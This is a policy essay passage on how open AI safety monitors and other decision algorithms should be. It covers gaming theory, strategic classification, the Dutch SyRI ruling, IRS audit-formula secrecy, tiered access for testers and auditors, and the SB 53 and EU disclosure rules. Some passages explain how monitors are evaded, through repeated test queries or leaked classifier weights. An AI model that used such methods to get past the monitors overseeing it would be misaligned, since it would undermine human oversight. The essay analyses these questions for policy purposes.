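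Suppose police stop 100 drivers under these guidelines, and 20 are couriers for large rings, 10 are small-time smugglers and 70 are innocent. If the rings learn to avoid the signs police look for and the police still stop 100 drivers, about 88 will be innocent.

The police can't keep such rules fully secret, because US law requires them to explain their grounds for suspicion. Bambauer and Zarsky don't argue for dropping this requirement. They see some value in gaming as a way for people to resist being judged by an algorithm. Van den Boom (2026) takes this idea further and proposes a "right to game" AI systems. Bambauer and Zarsky also warn that countermeasures can be unfair. Frequent changes favour the gamers with the most resources, and relying on postcodes may penalise people in poor neighbourhoods. Their defence of secrecy is therefore limited. They want lawmakers to say openly whether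 they put accuracy, autonomy, fairness or efficiency first, but they don't rank these values themselves.

Cofone and Strandburg think that governments and companies cite the threat of gaming far too readily. In their analysis, disclosure seriously increases harmful gaming only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The decision relies on a weak proxy, a measurable stand-in that is only loosely tied to what matters.
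2. The disclosure concerns features that people can change.
3. Changing those features, in whatever combination is needed, is worth the cost.
4. The change improves the result without making the person more deserving of it.

Canadian banks publish the measures they use to assess mortgage applicants, such as income, employment and savings. Cofone and Strandburg see no gaming of these measures, because applicants can't easily change them.

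A spam rule that matches particular phrases meets all four conditions, since a spammer can reword a message in minutes and it will still be spam. Most chatbot classifiers probably meet them too, because wording is easy to change. Under the framework, a company therefore has a reason to keep a classifier's weights private, but no reason to hide its overall error rate, because an adversary can't learn from that rate what to change.

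Cofone and Strandburg argue that complex algorithms are hard to game because people can't work out which combination of features to alter. This argument works less well for monitors. Lowd and Meek's simulated spammer didn't need to understand the whole filter, because it could keep testing messages until one got through. Complexity protects a parole program better because a prisoner can't test it thousands of times.

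### Gaming or complying?

Computer scientists study this problem under the name strategic classification. In *Strategic Classification* (2015), Moritz Hardt and colleagues describe a game between a "Jury", which publishes a classifier, and a "Contestant", who responds to it. A contestant with features x changes them to whatever features y give the highest value of

f(y) − c(x, y)

where f(y) is the value of the classifier's verdict to the contestant and c(x, y) is the cost of the change. The Jury wants the verdict after the change to match the contestant's true label before it.

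Suppose an online marketplace gives each would-be seller a trust score from 0 to 100 and wants to admit only those whose honest score is at least 60. Sellers are willing to raise their scores by up to 15 points to get in. If the marketplace publishes a pass mark of 60, everyone with an honest score of 45 or more will get in. If it publishes 75 instead, only those with an honest score of 60 or more will get in, which is exactly the group it wants.

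But the stricter rule burdens honest sellers. If 1,000 applicants are spread evenly over the scale, about 150 of them deserve to get in but now have to raise their scores first. If a fifth of those don't know how, or think it would be dishonest, the marketplace turns away 30 good sellers.

The Jury's problem is easy when there is a single score and everyone faces the same costs. With general costs, *Strategic Classification* proves that finding even a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, although the Jury knows everyone's true label. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that, under a standard assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can find even a rule that is better than its close alternatives. Both are worst-case results, so a defender may still find a good rule in practice.

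Another option is partial disclosure. In *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024), the organisation reveals a list of possible rules that includes the real one. Suppose the marketplace's pass mark is fixed at 70 and the other rules on the list are too strict for anyone to attempt. Sellers will raise their scores by up to 15 points if they are certain that the pass mark is 70, but by up to only 7.5 if they think there is a 50% chance that it is. The table adapts the numbers from one of the paper's proofs.

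| What sellers know | Chance they give to a pass mark of 70 | Lowest starting score that gets in | Mistakes per 1,000 applicants |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| The exact rule | 100% | 55 | 50 wrongly admitted |
| The full list of possible rules | 50% | 62.5 | 25 wrongly refused |
| A shorter list | 67% | 60 | None |

Here, partial disclosure works better than full disclosure or none. But the marketplace would need to know what sellers already believe, and the paper proves that choosing the best list is NP-hard if those beliefs can take any form. A marketplace free to change its pass mark could get the same result by openly setting it at 75. Deliberate vagueness is therefore most useful to an organisation that cannot change an imperfect rule.

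Hardt and colleagues' model fixes everyone's true label in advance, so it counts accepting someone who has really improved as a mistake. If a seller goes from 45 to 60 by delivering on time, the marketplace wants that seller, and publishing the rule has helped both sides. Cofone and Strandburg give the example of borrowers who learn that prompt payment raises their credit score and start paying on time.

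Publishing some safety monitors' rules can lead people to behave better. A business that adds an easy unsubscribe link to comply with Gmail's rules is sending better email. A developer who reads a chatbot's cybersecurity policy may drop a prohibited project or choose a permitted one. Publishing the classifier's weights would add little to this benefit, because the weights mainly help people find wording that passes, whatever the request is for.

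### SyRI and the Dutch court

The Dutch government used SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*) to look for welfare, tax and labour-law fraud. It linked records from different public bodies on people's work, taxes, property, housing, benefits and fines. According to AlgorithmWatch's *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned* (2020), it searched these records for "unlikely citizen profiles". A match could lead to a risk report, which marked a person or company as worth investigating.

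The responsible minister could pass these reports to the bodies that had requested the search and, on request, to police and prosecutors. A report could stay on a register for up to two years. People could ask whether they were on it, but the authorities did not separately inform them. Most projects launched from 2015 onwards focused on particular neighbourhoods, including several in Rotterdam.

Civil society groups sued the State in March 2018. They described SyRI as a dragnet that used data mining and deep learning to profile large numbers of citizens. The State disagreed but would not disclose the risk model or its indicators, even to the court, arguing that people who knew them could adjust their behaviour. The court therefore couldn't check the State's account of what SyRI was.

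Two writers who had joined the case as individuals could not pursue their claims. The judges found no concrete indication that SyRI had processed their data, and said a mere possibility wasn't enough. Several of the organisations could continue because they represented the general interest. SyRI didn't notify the people it examined, so without these organisations it might have been very hard to challenge.

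The Hague District Court (2020) considered whether the SyRI legislation struck a fair balance between preventing fraud and protecting privacy. It applied Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life but lets governments interfere when the law provides for it and it is necessary for aims such as economic wellbeing. The court interpreted Article 8 using EU data protection principles, including transparency, which requires organisations to make people aware of the risks, rules and safeguards involved in using their data.

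The court found the use of SyRI "insufficiently transparent and verifiable" and declared that the legislation had no binding effect. Human Rights Watch (2020) reported that the judges were not persuaded that the authorities had to hide how the risk model worked, and that people under suspicion could hardly challenge decisions without this information. Privacy First, one of the claimants, reported that several municipalities, including Rotterdam, had already stopped using SyRI in 2019 under pressure from the lawsuit.

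The judgment doesn't forbid every secret fraud model, because the court ruled only on the legislation "in its current form". That legislation combined very broad data collection with a hidden model and little notice to the people affected. A narrower system might have survived, especially if an independent body could have inspected the model. The State's argument about gaming failed partly because the State had given nobody outside government a way to verify its claims.

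### The formula for choosing tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has protected its secrets more successfully. It scores tax returns with a formula called DIF to help decide which ones to audit. Cofone and Strandburg report that the IRS keeps both the formula and the individual scores secret, although Americans can find out their credit scores. In a 2012 case, a federal court in California accepted that releasing the DIF scores could help people lower them and avoid audits. US freedom of information law also lets agencies withhold law-enforcement methods if disclosure could help people get around the law.

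Hiding individual scores makes sense if the formula is secret. One taxpayer who learned one score a year would discover very little about the formula, but thousands could pool their scores and returns to work out much of it.

The American case concerned whether the IRS had to release particular information, while the Dutch case concerned whether the whole SyRI system respected the right to privacy. Taxpayers also know that the IRS may check what they file. Anyone it audits is told about the audit and can use receipts to dispute the findings under public tax laws.

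Secrecy is easier to justify for the choice of whom to examine than for the final decision about them, though the contrast isn't complete, because SyRI also only selected people for investigation. A chatbot's monitor often makes both decisions at once, because a flag leads straight to a refusal. Someone who gets a refusal needs an explanation or an appeal more than someone whose message goes to a second, more careful reviewer.

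Even for audits, complete secrecy may be unnecessary. The IRS could publish how often high-scoring returns contain errors, and whether it wrongly selects some groups more often than others. Those figures would let outsiders judge the formula without revealing any taxpayer's score.

### Who should see what?

A company can give different people the information they need to comply with a monitor, correct it or check it, without publishing everything.

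| Who | What they receive | What they can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Written policy, overall error rates and test results | Follow the rules and compare monitors |
| People the monitor flags | Notice, a general reason and an appeal | Correct a mistake |
| Vetted testers | Query access without the usual bans | Find evasions and report them privately |
| Auditors | Rules, weights, threshold and records | Check the company's claims |

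Public error rates should break down false positives by type of user and request, which would expose the problem with the nurses' questions. A similar breakdown of false negatives is riskier. If a company announces that its monitor misses 40% of harmful requests in one language, adversaries learn which language to use. The company could give that breakdown to testers and auditors first and publish it after fixing the weakness.

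US credit law offers a model for explaining individual decisions. According to Bambauer and Zarsky, it requires disclosure of the four main factors that hurt a person's credit score. This could help someone game the score, but it reveals much less than publishing the formula would. An appeal also gives an adversary another verdict, but at one appeal a day, 9,000 queries would take almost 25 years.

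Giving vetted testers access addresses the problem that Park and Park identified, that secrecy can deter honest searchers more than malicious ones. A company can make its monitor easier for honest testers to examine while keeping it hard for everyone else, and a bounty gives testers more reason to look for flaws. Anthropic's bounty programmes work roughly like this. Government testers such as AISI add a check by people the company doesn't pay.

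Each extra tester increases the risk of a leak. If each has an independent 0.5% chance of leaking what they learn, the chance of at least one leak is 1.5% with three testers and 63% with 200. Because a company can't recall leaked weights, it makes sense to give query access to hundreds of people and the weights to very few, preferably on computers the company controls.

In *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma*, Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya (2021) discuss who should have access to tools that detect AI-generated or altered media. They note that these tools become easier to evade as more people can use them. After consulting people from universities, technology platforms, the media and civil society, they conclude that no single approach is best.

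A local newspaper may need to check a suspicious video just as urgently as a large platform does. Putting a detector for forged videos on a public website lets forgers test their work against it, but if only approved organisations can use it, the newspaper may have to wait for one of them to help. Vetting can therefore favour well-connected organisations, unless the company that controls access publishes its criteria and helps smaller applicants meet them. The same problem arises when an AI company chooses which researchers may test its monitor.

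Auditors need the most access because they have to check that the other information is true. An auditor can compare the published policy with the classifier's actual decisions, confirm that the company tested the version it uses, and check whether the classifier wrongly flags particular groups. This works only if the auditor is free to report bad results. If the company chooses the auditor, pays the bill and decides what to publish, outsiders still have to trust the company.

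### What must frontier AI developers publish?

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to large frontier developers, companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. As enacted, the law requires them to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved.

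SB 53 lets developers redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the unredacted version for five years, which investigators could examine if a company's claims later look doubtful. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

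The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter relies more on confidential disclosure. Developers of the most capable models give the European Commission's AI Office their safety framework and a detailed report on each model. They publish summaries only where needed to assess or reduce serious risks, and may remove details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could enforce the duties behind the code from 2 August 2026.

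The code also asks developers to give suitable independent evaluators, much like the vetted testers in the table, free access to their models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. These versions help evaluators learn what a model could do if its monitor failed, but they need the guarded version to test the monitor itself.

Neither text specifically requires a company to publish its monitor's false-positive rate or to let users appeal wrongful refusals. Both focus on catastrophic or systemic risks, so a company whose monitor blocked a fifth of nurses' questions about overdoses could meet their publication requirements without disclosing this.
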